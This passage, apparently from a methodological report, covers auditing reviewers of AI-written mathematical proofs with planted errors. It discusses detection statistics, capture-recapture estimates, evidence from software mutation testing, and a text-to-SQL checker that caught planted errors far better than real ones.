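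An adjudicator can also hold a proof to the wrong standard, as happened in a study of Euclid's *Elements*. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had Claude Opus 4.6 prove each of the book's 465 propositions three times. An AI judge compared these proofs with those in Thomas Heath's English translation and, using a separate check of the geometry, flagged 29 of the 1,395 AI proofs as wrong. Two of the study's authors reviewed every flag, confirmed 26 and overturned 3.

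All three mistaken flags concerned Propositions 9.9 and 9.10. The statements given to Claude mention only square numbers, but Heath's proofs also cover cubes, so the judge wrongly concluded that Claude had left out a case. An expert who knows a reference solution well could easily make the same mistake, so the adjudicator should judge each objection against the theorem as stated.

Three wrong flags in 29 is about 10%, but they all came from one misunderstanding, so the next study might have none or a dozen. The experts also saw the judge's explanation, which may have made them more likely to agree. And they checked the flagged proofs much more thoroughly than the rest. Of the 371 proofs that the judge considered valid but different from Heath's, they read a random 18 and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 15%. An auditor who rechecks only surprising objections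 would likewise miss scoring mistakes in the other reports, so it makes sense to recheck a few that seemed easy to score, including some apparent misses.

Li and colleagues told their judge to presume that a proof was valid and to call it wrong only for one of three defects: a claim without support, a citation that merely restates the claim, or a conclusion that doesn't follow. This rule protects proofs from careless accusations, but in an audit it could lead the adjudicator to count a correct but badly explained objection as a false alarm. The adjudicator should therefore first try to work out the best version of the reviewer's point.

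Suppose reviewers object to 8 of 40 clean controls, an apparent false alarm rate of 20%. The adjudicator finds that four objections are mistaken, two identify minor slips and two concern disputed gaps. The false alarm rate is then 10%, or 15% if the auditor counts the disputed gaps as false alarms.

### Finding errors and being quick to object

Two groups of reviewers, such as those with and without a warning, may differ in sensitivity (how well they tell altered proofs from clean ones) or only in their threshold for objecting. A standard statistic, d′ ("d prime"), measures sensitivity separately from that threshold.

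The idea is that every proof leaves a reviewer with some amount of doubt. Altered proofs cause more doubt on average, but the amounts overlap, because some clean proofs are confusing and some planted errors are nearly invisible. The reviewer objects whenever the doubt passes a threshold. If the doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of proof, d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The formula is

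d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

A group that detects 60% of the planted errors and raises false alarms in 10% of the clean controls has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53. Another group detects 75% but raises false alarms in 25%, which gives 0.674 + 0.674, or about 1.35. The second group finds more errors but is worse at telling altered proofs from clean ones. The formula predicts that the first group would find about 81% of the errors if it objected more readily and raised false alarms in 25% of the clean controls, while the second would find only about 53% if it were cautious enough to raise them in 10%.

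The second group may be the better one to hire as it stands, despite its lower d′, if a false alarm takes up an author's afternoon and a missed error leads to a retraction. But d′ is still useful for deciding what to change. The first group may only need encouragement to report more of its doubts, which wouldn't help a group that can't tell good steps from bad ones.

Adjudication can change the result. In the earlier example, the ranking of the two groups depended on whether four objections were right. If the auditor had used the unadjudicated false alarm rate of 20%, the first group's d′ would have been 1.09, well below the second group's.

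The formula for d′ comes from experiments with yes-or-no answers, in which guessing gives a d′ of 0. In an audit, a guesser would raise false alarms but almost never name the right step, so d′ understates how well reviewers can tell altered proofs from clean ones. The auditor can also calculate d′ from bare verdicts, using the shares of altered and clean proofs that reviewers reject for any reason. If there are no false alarms, the formula gives infinity. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of reviews, which turns 0 out of 40 into about 1.2%.

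The assumption of two equally wide bell curves is doubtful as well, because the auditor deliberately varies how subtle the planted errors are. Confidence ratings make the results depend less on this assumption. In the study of microcalcifications, readers rated each finding from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as positive. If mathematicians rated their objections the same way, the auditor could calculate the detection and false alarm rates at several cutoffs, first counting only the objections that reviewers were sure of and then adding the more tentative ones. One group is clearly better at discriminating if it detects more errors at every false alarm rate.

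With 40 altered and 40 clean reviews per group, the difference between 1.53 and 1.35 would mean very little, because its 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 0.9. Using fewer clean controls would widen that margin. Zubeldia and colleagues had their AI reviewers read 15 clean copies and 45 altered ones in each field, so they could measure detections more precisely than false alarms.

### How precise a detection rate is

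If reviewers find 24 of 40 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 45% to 74%. The Wilson interval works better for small samples than the textbook "plus or minus" formula. In a batch with 20 seriously flawed proofs, reviewers with a 45% detection rate would miss about 11, and reviewers with a 74% rate would miss about 5.

Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the 40 reviews as independent. Reviews by the same person tend to be similar, since a careful reader is careful every time. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if one person's reviews are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if each person finds either everything or nothing.

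Suppose ten people each review four altered proofs and the correlation is 0.2. The standard correction divides the number of reviews by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6, so the 40 reviews provide about as much information as 25 independent ones, and the interval widens to 41–77%. If 20 people review two altered proofs each, the divisor is 1.2, and the 40 reviews are equivalent to about 33 independent ones. For the same total number of reviews, it is therefore better to recruit more reviewers than to give each one more proofs.

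Nobody knows the right correlation for research mathematicians. The spread of scores among the *BMJ* reviewers, who had nine major errors to find, implies a value of at least 0.12. A value of 0.2 is therefore a reasonable assumption for planning, and the auditor can replace it with an estimate from the audit's results.

Reviews of the same planted error are also correlated, because some errors are easier to find than others. If two people review each error and this correlation is 0.3, the divisor for the 20 reviewers rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and their 40 reviews provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. The correlation matters because an audit is usually meant to measure how well mathematicians find errors in general. An auditor who only wanted to know how well they find these particular 20 errors could ignore it.

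Comparing two detection rates takes far more data than estimating one. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true detection rate of 60% from one of 45%, an audit needs about 173 reviews of altered proofs in each group. If each person does four reviews, and results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.2, that rises to about 277 reviews, or 70 reviewers, per group. At ten hours per review, the two groups would spend more than 5,500 hours on altered proofs alone.

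### A result that disappeared

Kwon's study shows what can happen when researchers count repeated reviews as independent. Kwon planted defects in eight code files and ran four AI review setups on each file three times, for 24 runs per setup. One setup read the code once and found the defect in 14 runs. Two others read the code twice and found the defect in 18 and 22 runs. The fourth, an outside tool, found it in 9 runs, though 7 of its runs produced no output.

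A standard test overstates the evidence for two of these differences because it treats each setup's 24 runs as independent. It gave p-values of 0.017 for 22 against 14 and 0.019 for 18 against 9, both below the usual cutoff of 0.05. Repeating a run added little information, since in 21 of the 32 combinations of file and setup the AI found the defect in all three runs or in none. For the single-reading setup, the intraclass correlation was about 0.5, so its 24 runs gave about as much information as 12 independent runs.

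Kwon therefore repeated the analysis with the file as the unit. The setups that found 22 and 14 defects had done equally well on three of the eight files, and the first had done better on the other five. If there were no real difference between them, each setup would be equally likely to do better on any of those five files. The chance that the same setup would do better on all five is 2 in 32, or 0.0625, which is above the cutoff. The other p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.109, so neither result was still significant.

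Correcting only for the number of comparisons would also have made both results non-significant. Kwon had made four, and the more comparisons a researcher makes, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. An auditor who compares specialists with non-specialists, subtle errors with obvious ones, and one field with another will have the same problem, and should name the most important comparison in advance.

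A further check undermined the comparison even more. The two setups that read the code twice used identical stored prompts for their first reading, yet one found the defect in 15 runs and the other in 20. The second reading contributed only 2 of the 8 extra detections that separated 22 from 14. The other 6 were there after the first reading, before the setups had done anything different. Two groups of mathematicians could easily differ as much by chance, so the auditor should assign mathematicians to groups at random and give both groups the same planted errors.

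The experiment was too small to show whether a second reading helps. Kwon estimates that detecting a moderate to fairly large advantage would take between 12 and 25 files, and that running the same eight files more often would not help. In an audit, the equivalent of adding files is adding planted errors and reviewers.

### What a small audit can still establish

Forty reviews are enough to rule out extreme claims. If reviewers found 8 of 40 fatal errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 10% to 35%, or somewhat wider after correcting for repeated reviews. That would rule out the claim that experts reliably catch such errors. If they found 24, the data would rule out a detection rate of 90%.

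A small audit can detect very large differences. Telling a 90% detection rate from a 40% one takes only about 13 reviews per group, or 21 after multiplying by 1.6 to allow for clustering. That might be enough to compare the most obvious errors with the subtlest, but not to compare two similar groups of reviewers.

Comparing the same reviews before and after a change is often more informative than comparing groups. In all 35 cases where Kwon's first reading had found a defect, the second reading kept it. When reviewers miss an error, an auditor can make the same kind of comparison by returning the proof and telling them it contains one.

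Individual misses can be worth reporting too. If four specialists each spend ten hours on a proof and all overlook the same fatal error, that is little evidence about the average detection rate, but it proves that a proof can be wrong even when four specialists agree on it. Their notes may show whether they skipped the step, trusted a citation or made a mistake when checking the calculation. The auditor should publish such cases alongside the rates, with the number of reviewers, errors and reviews behind each figure, so that later audits can combine their results with these.

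## Whether planted errors are a fair guide to natural ones

After reviewers have gone through a batch of unchecked AI proofs, an organization usually wants to know how many natural errors remain in the proofs they cleared. A method that Harlan Mills proposed for software in 1972 estimates this number from the detection rate for planted errors, but it works only if reviewers find natural and planted errors equally often. Tests of that assumption in software have had mixed results, and in October 2026 two researchers described an automated checker for which it fails badly.

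### Mills's estimate

Suppose a company has 66 unchecked proofs. An auditor mixes in 20 altered proofs, each with one planted error, and the reviewers find 12 of the 20 errors. They also find one natural error in each of 6 company proofs, and an adjudicator confirms all 6.

The reviewers found 60% of the planted errors, so Mills's method assumes that they found 60% of the natural ones too. The estimate is

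natural total = planted errors × natural errors found ÷ planted errors found = 20 × 6 ÷ 12 = 10.

That leaves 4 natural errors somewhere in the 60 proofs that the reviewers cleared.

An exercise in Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* uses larger numbers. Testers seed 100 faults in a program and later find 73 of them and 219 real ones. If 219 is 73% of the real faults, the program originally had 300 real faults and 81 remain. The estimate is much rougher with only 20 planted errors. Allowing only for chance, the reviewers' true rate of finding planted errors could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, which would put the total number of natural errors between about 8 and 16.

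A bigger audit would narrow that range, but it wouldn't correct the estimate if natural errors are harder to find than planted ones. Suppose reviewers find 60% of planted errors but only 30% of natural ones. The 6 natural errors they found are then 30% of 20, and they missed 14 instead of 4. The table shows other possibilities.

| Natural detection rate | Compared with the planted rate of 60% | Estimated natural total | Estimated number missed |
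|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.25 times | 8 | 2 |
| 60% | Equal | 10 | 4 |
| 45% | Three quarters | 13 | 7 |
| 30% | Half | 20 | 14 |
| 15% | A quarter | 40 | 34 |

The reviewers' reports could be identical in all five cases, so the auditor can't tell from them which row is right. Mills's method assumes the second row, where planted and natural errors are equally easy to find on average. Under this assumption, called equal detectability, one planted error can still be much easier to find than one natural error without biasing the estimate.

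### An estimate without planted errors

Two referees who read the same proofs independently can provide another estimate of the number of natural errors. Suppose the first finds 8 and the second finds 6, including 4 that the first also found. The second referee's 6 errors serve as a small test of the first referee, who found two thirds of them. If the first referee found two thirds of all the errors, the total is 12, because 8 is two thirds of 12. The referees have found 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 different errors between them, so about 2 remain.

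Comparing the errors that two referees find in the same proof gives an estimate of how many it contains, much as biologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The main advantage is that nobody has to imitate a natural error. But the method assumes that the second referee is no more likely to find an error the first referee found than any other error, which is false when some errors are easy for everyone to find.

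Suppose the proofs contain 18 errors, 3 of them blatant and 15 subtle. Both referees find all the blatant ones. The first also finds 5 of the subtle errors, and the second finds 3. Since the first finds a third of the subtle errors, we can expect 1 of the second's 3 to be among the first's 5. The first referee then has 8 errors, the second has 6, and they share 4. These are the same numbers that gave an estimate of 12, but the true total is 18, so the referees have missed 8 errors instead of 2. The blatant errors account for 3 of the 4 shared errors, which makes both referees look more thorough than they are with subtle errors.

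The underestimate can be much larger than this. If all 4 shared errors were blatant, the overlap would give no upper limit on the number of subtle ones. An error that no referee could find does not affect the estimate.

Software errors vary widely in how often they cause failures. In an experiment described in *Software reliability*, researchers repeatedly ran a program on independently generated inputs and estimated how often each error made it fail. The rates differed so much that they invalidated many popular models of software reliability. Each correction also cut the program's overall failure rate by roughly the same proportion, so later corrections prevented far fewer failures than early ones. If proofs are similar, we can learn little about the remaining errors from the ones referees find first.

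The estimate can also be too high. If one referee checks mainly the analysis in a proof and the other mainly the combinatorics, they will find few of the same errors, even if both are excellent. If they find 8 and 6 errors with only 1 in common, the estimate rises to 48.

Planted errors can help correct this estimate, because the auditor knows how many there are. Suppose one referee finds 12 of 20 planted errors, another finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The two-referee method gives 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15, a quarter below the true figure. If the method also underestimates the natural errors by a quarter, its estimate of 12 natural errors should be corrected to 16. This correction assumes that difficulty varies by about the same proportion among planted errors as among natural ones, which is a weaker assumption than that the two kinds are equally hard on average.

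### Three uses of a planted-error score

Equal detectability, the strongest of three claims an auditor might want to make, means that reviewers who find 60% of planted errors also find about 60% of natural ones. Mills's estimate depends on it, and so does any statement about how many flawed proofs have passed review.

An organization choosing between two groups of reviewers only needs planted errors to rank the groups correctly. Suppose one group finds 80% of planted errors and 40% of natural ones, while the other finds 40% and 20%. The rates for planted errors are twice those for natural ones, but the organization can still use them to identify the better group.

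An organization might also use planted errors to judge changes in the review process. If paying reviewers for twice as many hours raises the detection rate for planted errors from 50% to 70%, the organization would want to know that the rate for natural errors also rises, though not necessarily by the same amount.

If reviewers always found natural errors at some fixed fraction of the rate for planted ones, a test with planted errors would rank reviewers correctly and show whether a change helped or hurt, even though the measured rate was wrong. But the fraction could depend on the reviewer or on the change the organization makes, so each claim needs its own evidence.

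### Equal rates in software

Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, tested the assumptions behind Mills's method. They made 408 altered versions, each with one seeded error, from 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written independently to do the same job. They measured how hard an error was to find by the average time a program ran before it failed.

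*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, a summary of the experiment, reports that both seeded and natural errors could be arbitrarily hard to locate. It cites this as support for the assumption that the two are about equally difficult to find. This support is fairly weak, because two groups of errors can cover the same range of difficulty and still differ greatly in average difficulty.

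Two other assumptions were less accurate. Errors of the same type were not equally difficult, so matching the types may not be enough to make planted errors representative. Errors also interfered with each other, because a seeded error occasionally corrected a natural one. The same could happen in a proof if the auditor flipped a sign that the AI system had already got wrong.

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared planted and real faults more precisely. Their main program was Space, from the European Space Agency, which has almost 6,000 lines of code and 38 known faults found during testing and use. They produced mutants of it automatically by replacing a constant, swapping an operator, reversing a condition or deleting a statement. Then they drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests from a large pool. On average, a set detected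 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults, so the two were almost equally easy to detect.

The results for the other seven programs were very different. These programs were small, at most about 500 lines each, and ten people had written their faults by hand, trying to make them realistic. The test sets detected 90% to 99% of the mutants in these programs, but only 63% to 93% of the handwritten faults. The gap ranged from 6 to 34 percentage points.

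Andrews and colleagues concluded that the handwritten faults were harder to detect than real ones. A single test from the pool detected a real fault in Space 14% of the time on average, compared with 3.5% for the handwritten faults in the small programs. The people who assembled the handwritten faults had discarded about 38% of the original suggestions as too easy to detect, and only 18% as too hard. This selection is a more likely explanation for the difference than weaker tests, because the tests for the small programs were generally better at detecting mutants than the tests for Space.

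None of the programs had both real and handwritten faults, which weakens the argument, but it is still a useful warning for anyone who plants errors in proofs. An auditor who throws out every error that looks too obvious could end up with a set that is harder than the natural errors, and would then underestimate the reviewers. The first row of the earlier table shows this case, with reviewers missing only 2 natural errors instead of 4.

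A test suite runs the program and compares the output with the right answer, so a fault's plausibility doesn't affect whether the suite catches it. But a mathematician has to notice that a plausible sentence is false. Natural errors might therefore be much harder for a reader to catch than a comparison of test suites would suggest.

### A checker that caught planted errors but not real ones

A study of AI-written database queries comes closer to this situation, because the checker had to judge whether an answer made sense. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) examined a system in which the model GPT-5.1 answers questions by writing queries in SQL, the standard database language. An automated checker scores each answer, then shows it, shows it with a warning, or withholds it. The score combines mechanical checks, a smaller AI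 model's judgment of the answer, and how closely five separate attempts at the question agree.

They first ran the system on BIRD, a public collection of 1,534 questions with reference answers. They then planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, with 60 examples of each. If an error changed the query, they ran the altered query and had the model rewrite its answer from the new results, so the text never contradicted the data. This is a good equivalent of editing the later steps of a proof to fit a planted error.

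Mechanical rules could catch four of the kinds of error, such as a query that names a nonexistent table, and the checker withheld all 240 answers containing them. Catching the other four kinds depended on the AI judge. The table compares these four with the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 produced by itself. For planted errors, the last column gives the share of the same answers that the checker withheld before they were altered. For real errors, it gives the share of correct answers that the checker withheld.

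| Error | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: wrong time window | 90% | 42% |
| Planted: wrong aggregate (the wrong way of combining values) | 75% | 38% |
| Planted: changed intent | 75% | 33% |
| Planted: partial answer | 70% | 33% |
| Real errors by GPT-5.1 | 44% | 36% |

The checker let through more than half of the real wrong answers, although anyone judging by the planted errors alone would have expected it to stop most of them.

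Both the planted and the real results look worse in light of the last column. The checker withheld 37% of the correct answers before they were altered, so it would have withheld many of the altered ones even if it had noticed nothing. Over the four kinds of planted error, the share withheld rose to 78% after alteration, an increase of 41 percentage points. The difference between real wrong answers and correct ones was only 8 points. The checker's sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1 on planted errors and 0.2 on real ones, which means it could barely tell the model's real mistakes from correct answers.

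Another AI model, GPT-5.4, labeled the answers right or wrong, and its labels were not perfectly reliable. When Venkat and Anjali repeated the labeling with a rebuilt version, 114 answers changed from wrong to right and 18 changed from right to wrong. Right answers mislabeled as wrong would make the checker look worse at catching real errors, but probably not by much. Even if 30% of the answers labeled wrong were right, and the checker withheld those as often as other right answers, it would have withheld only about 47% of the truly wrong ones.

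The researchers founded the company that develops the system, but the result reflects poorly on their design. They also ran the checker on a second set of questions, Spider, where it withheld 55% of the wrong answers and 49% of the correct ones. Spider had only 73 wrong answers, but the gap between the two rates is about as small as it was on BIRD.

One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-5.1 seldom made the kinds of errors that were planted. Real answers that the judge flagged for misunderstanding the question were right only 32.5% of the time, compared with 73% overall, so the flag was informative. But the judge flagged at most 5.5% of real answers for this, although 27% were wrong.

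Real errors can also be more convincing than planted ones. In an illustrative case from Venkat and Anjali, someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. A sensible query counts the rows that name the state in the location column and returns 2. The right answer is 213, because the organization stopped filling in that column years ago. The query runs properly and the arithmetic is correct, so a judge who reads the database the same way will find nothing wrong. A proof can fail like this too if it uses a standard term that has a slightly different meaning in the cited paper.

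Planted errors in proofs may also be easier to find than natural ones because they go into proofs that the AI system got right, and the problems it gets wrong probably tend to be harder. Even an exact copy of a natural error could be easier to find in the proof where it is planted because the surrounding argument is easier to follow. An auditor can reduce this difference by planting errors in correct proofs for problems on which the system often fails.

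The checker here was automated, and its judge came from the same company as the model that wrote the answers. A mathematician is less likely to share an AI system's misunderstandings, so the gap could be smaller for human reviewers. But Wu and colleagues' small language models showed a similar gap, and so did Claude Sonnet 4, between requested and accidental bugs it was fixing.

The evidence about people is harder to interpret. Medical reviewers did worse at finding natural reporting deficiencies than at finding the *BMJ*'s planted errors, but these results come from separate studies of different kinds of fault.

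Assuming that planted and natural errors are equally easy to detect is therefore a poor default. The assumption held almost exactly for the mutants of one program but failed badly for the database checker, and the handwritten faults suggest that planted errors can even be harder to detect than natural ones. An auditor who publishes Mills's estimate should show how it changes if reviewers catch natural errors at half the rate of planted ones.

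### Ranking reviewers

The evidence about rankings comes mostly from test suites, which are collections of tests that programmers run on a program. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues compared suites using 357 real faults from five Java programs and about 230,000 mutants. Suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, and the correlation was usually moderate or strong. Better code coverage didn't fully explain this, because the pattern held when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites being compared ran.

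They didn't control for the size of the test suite, however. Larger suites detect more mutants and more real faults, so the two detection rates would rise together even if they were otherwise barely related. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, using about 300 real faults in C and Java programs. Most of the correlations between mutant detection and real fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 when the suites were all the same size.

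For reviewers, the equivalent of size is probably hours spent. A mathematician who reads a proof for 20 hours will find more planted and natural errors than one who stops after 2. The two detection rates could therefore be well correlated across reviewers just because some work longer. This is not a problem if the organization wants to know whose clean reports to trust, because the long hours help make those reports reliable. But if it will pay everyone for exactly ten hours, the weak correlations are more relevant, and a slightly higher score on planted errors would be a bad reason to prefer one reviewer over another.

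Papadakis and colleagues also found a likely reason for the weak correlations. For half of the real faults, at least one mutant behaved almost identically, with a similarity of 0.9 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. But fewer than 1% of the mutants were good matches, so the overall score mostly reflected mutants that had little to do with the real faults. An audit needs a higher proportion of good matches, because a set of 20 planted errors might easily contain only two or three that resemble the AI system's own mistakes.

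The choice of planted errors can affect the result even when the real faults stay the same. Just and colleagues report that Namin and Kakarla repeated the experiment on Space with the same 38 faults but produced the mutants with a different tool, and found only a weak correlation.

Rankings are especially unreliable when the checkers work in different ways. Roy, Pandey and colleagues (2018) point out that the bugs LAVA, an automated tool, inserts into programs appear only when part of the input equals one particular 32-bit number. Random testing would need billions of attempts to hit that number, but a method that analyzes the program's branches can find it directly. A contest on LAVA bugs would therefore make the second method look far better than it is. An audit comparing mathematicians with AI checkers could be unfair in the same way. For instance, planted slips in long calculations would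 favor the AI checkers.

The mix of error types can also reverse the ranking of two reviewers, even if reviewers find planted and natural errors of each type equally often. Suppose Anna finds 90% of false citations but only 30% of wrong calculations, while Ben finds 50% and 60%. If the planted errors are mostly false citations and the natural ones are nearly all wrong calculations, Anna will score higher on the test even though Ben finds more natural errors.

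| Set of errors | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: three quarters false citations, one quarter wrong calculations | 75% | 52.5% |
| Natural: one quarter false citations, three quarters wrong calculations | 45% | 57.5% |

Anna looks much better in the audit, but Ben would catch more of the natural errors. The auditor can correct for this by calculating a detection rate for each type of error and weighting the types by how often they occur naturally. The correction is incomplete because errors of the same type can differ in difficulty, as Knight and Ammann found. It also requires a good count of natural errors by type and enough planted errors of each type to give usable rates.

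An audit can therefore support broad rankings, such as placing a group that finds 80% of varied planted errors above one that finds 40% in the same number of hours, but not rankings of individual mathematicians based on small differences in their scores.

### Judging whether a change helps

There is somewhat better evidence that when a test suite improves at detecting natural errors, it also improves at detecting planted ones. Just and colleagues studied cases where programmers had discovered a real fault and added or strengthened a test to expose it. The improved suite also detected more mutants (planted errors) in 362 of 480 cases, or 75%. In the 258 cases where the new test didn't run any additional code, it did so 59% of the time.

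They then examined the 95 faults for which mutant detection hadn't improved at all. For 63 of them, no sensible kind of small automatic change would have helped. Most of the 63 involved a wrong algorithm, which the programmers had to rewrite or modify. In proofs, the closest equivalent is an argument whose whole strategy fails, and an auditor who only alters single steps will never plant that kind of error.

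Another fault was in a program that tested whether u or v was zero by checking whether their product was zero. This test is correct for ordinary numbers, but a computer's integers wrap around when they get too large, so two large nonzero numbers can have a product of zero. An AI system could make the same mistake in a proof by applying a rule for ordinary numbers to arithmetic modulo 6, where 2 times 3 is zero.

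Papadakis and colleagues also tested the converse, whether suites with better planted scores are better at detecting natural faults. Among suites of the same size, they compared the 10% that detected the most mutants with all the others. The top suites were significantly more likely to detect 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. So a large improvement in the planted score usually indicates better detection of natural faults, though small differences between ordinary suites indicate very little.

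The database study shows how this can go wrong. Venkat and Anjali replaced their complicated score with a simpler one, the share of the five attempts that agreed with the answer shown. They compared it with a version that added several checks, including the four mechanical ones that had caught every planted error of their kind. On Spider, the added checks stopped the system from showing 166 answers without a warning, of which 157 were correct and 9 were wrong. They didn't lead the system to withhold any more wrong answers. A test on planted errors would have made the same checks look very successful.

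The checks were sound, but they looked for bad joins and missing tables, errors that GPT-5.1 rarely made on clean public databases. An organization could make a similar mistake by training its reviewers to look up every citation. If half of the planted errors were false citations, this training would sharply raise the detection rate for planted errors but might barely change the rate for natural ones.

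A rise or fall in the detection rate for planted errors is most trustworthy when the change in the review process has nothing to do with how the auditor chose those errors. More review time or a second reader should help with many kinds of error, so a clear rise in the rate is decent evidence of a real improvement. A checklist or training course based on earlier planted errors needs a test on natural ones. It also helps to check whether detection rose for most types of error, since a targeted change would mainly affect one or two.

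### A comparison set of natural errors

The most direct test for proofs is to give the same reviewers both planted and natural errors. This requires a set of AI-written proofs whose natural errors have already been located. If ordinary referees found all of those errors on a first reading, the set will contain mostly easy ones, and natural errors will look easier to catch than they are. The set should therefore include errors found late or by formal checking.

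For example, in February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof's first batch. For some problems, people chose the best of several attempts, and the company also had the model go back and forth with ChatGPT to verify its work. OpenAI posted the proofs on February 14. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it said it had initially believed its answer to problem 2 was probably correct, but had concluded it was wrong after First Proof's official commentary and further analysis by the mathematical community.

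A proof like this is valuable because it convinced people who had every reason to check it. Before using it, the auditor would need an expert to identify the step that fails and explain in writing why it fails, since knowing only that the proof is wrong isn't enough to judge whether a reviewer has found the error. Because the problem and the proof are public, the auditor would also have to exclude reviewers who followed the discussion.

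Other candidates, all missed at first, are the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw manuscripts in October, the faulty rule in ChatGPT's draft for Erdős Problem 650, and the mistake in the draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture.

A set made up entirely of errors that someone has already missed would be too hard. Formal checking offers a fairer sample. An auditor could take unchecked AI proofs at random, have experts translate each one into Lean line by line, and record every step that fails. This finds errors whether or not a reader would notice them. The translators must not correct the text without saying so, as AI translators often do. An expert also has to confirm each error, because a step that fails to translate isn't necessarily wrong. The main drawback is the amount of work. If 10% of the proofs contain a serious error, finding ten errors would mean translating about 100 proofs.

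Until someone funds that, the auditor can combine errors from different sources and report a separate rate for each. If reviewers find 55% of the natural errors that earlier referees caught and 25% of those that were discovered late, the rate for natural errors in general probably lies between the two.

The test can be part of an ordinary audit. Twenty reviewers could each receive two altered proofs, two proofs with natural errors and two clean controls, in random order and without knowing which are which. The altered proofs should match the naturally flawed ones in field, length and severity. Each flawed proof should ideally have only one known fatal error, so that the same scoring rules apply to all the reports.

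This gives 40 reviews of each kind of error. If reviewers really caught 60% of planted errors and 30% of natural ones, a test of this size would detect the difference nearly 80% of the time, or somewhat less often after allowing for repeated reviews. It couldn't distinguish 60% from 50%, but that difference would raise Mills's estimate only from 10 natural errors to 12, while a rate of 30% would raise it to 20.

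Whether planted errors rank individual reviewers the same way natural ones do is much harder to test. Suppose that people's true ability to find planted errors perfectly matched their ability to find natural ones, and that the correlation between one person's reviews was 0.2. If each person reviewed two proofs of each kind, their two scores would have an average correlation of only about 0.33. With ten of each kind it would be about 0.7, but each reviewer would have to read 20 flawed proofs. So a weak correlation in a small audit doesn't show that planted errors rank people badly. A more practical test is to compare groups that differ a lot, such as specialists and non-specialists, and see whether the same group does better on both kinds of error.

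An audit that compares two groups of reviewers, such as those who have received a warning and those who haven't, should give both groups some naturally flawed proofs. This tests whether detection of natural errors changes in the same direction as detection of planted ones. If warned reviewers caught more planted errors but no more natural ones, that would suggest the warning mainly helps people find what auditors plant.

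Finally, an auditor can check Mills's estimate by having experts translate some of the cleared proofs into Lean. In the company's batch, the method estimated that 4 natural errors remained in the 60 cleared proofs. Suppose each flawed proof contains one error, and the experts translate 20 of the 60, chosen at random. If the reviewers missed 4 errors, the experts should find one or two flawed proofs, and the chance of finding four or more is about 1%. If the reviewers missed 14, the experts should find four or five, and finding fewer than two would be about as unlikely. If they found two or three, the result would be inconclusive, and they would have to translate more of the proofs.

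## Repeating the audit as AI models improve

A single audit tests one group of reviewers on proofs from one generation of AI models. If experts gradually stopped catching flawed proofs, their employer might not notice, because it would just receive more reports of no errors.

Suppose this year 20 of 100 proofs contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60% of them, so they report 12 errors and miss 8. Next year only 10 of 100 proofs are flawed, but reviewers catch 20% of the errors, so they report 2 and miss 8. Just as many flawed proofs get through, although the drop in reported errors from 12 to 2 looks like great progress by the AI systems. Repeating the audit could reveal that the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 60% to 20% before anyone builds on one of the 8 flawed results.

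### Other reasons for a falling rate

A lower detection rate in the second audit wouldn't by itself show that experts are getting worse at catching errors. The proofs may be longer, for example, which would leave reviewers less time for each page. A reviewer with ten hours has an hour per page for a 10-page proof but only half an hour per page for a 20-page one. First Proof capped the human solutions to its problems at 5 pages in its first batch and 8 in its second, as Abouzaid and colleagues report, and at 12 in its third. AI proofs can be far longer. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes an unreleased 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics.

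Reviewers may also be busier. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that the threat to peer review is one of mathematicians' worries after OpenAI's October release. If the busiest specialists decline to take part, the detection rate can fall even though no reviewer has got worse at finding errors. Suppose specialists find 70% of planted errors and other mathematicians find 40%. A pool with two specialists for every non-specialist averages 60%, while a pool with the reverse ratio averages 50%.

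If the detection rate falls in the second audit, the auditor may have become better at hiding errors, or the scorers may have become stricter. Changes in the audit can also hide a real decline. If reviewers get twice as many paid hours in the second audit, a steady rate could mean that they now need twice as long to do equally well.

### First Proof's third batch

First Proof measures AI systems, not referees, but its results show how easily two rounds of the same test can stop being comparable. In October 2026 its best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of ten problems, up from six in June. OpenAI's own model went from five to seven. (First Proof credited both with two more in its press release, but the June verdicts give ProofCouncil only six passes.)

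Part of ProofCouncil's improvement may be accidental. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), repeated timeouts from OpenAI's servers kept the system from submitting an answer to problem 6 in June. Two other systems that used the same OpenAI model gave essentially flawless answers to that problem, so ProofCouncil might well have solved it too.

The scoring also changed. In June, editors passed any proof that needed at most minor revisions. In October, the pass mark was an average referee score of 0.5. *From Solvers to Research* explains that a wrong proof could now score below zero, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero.

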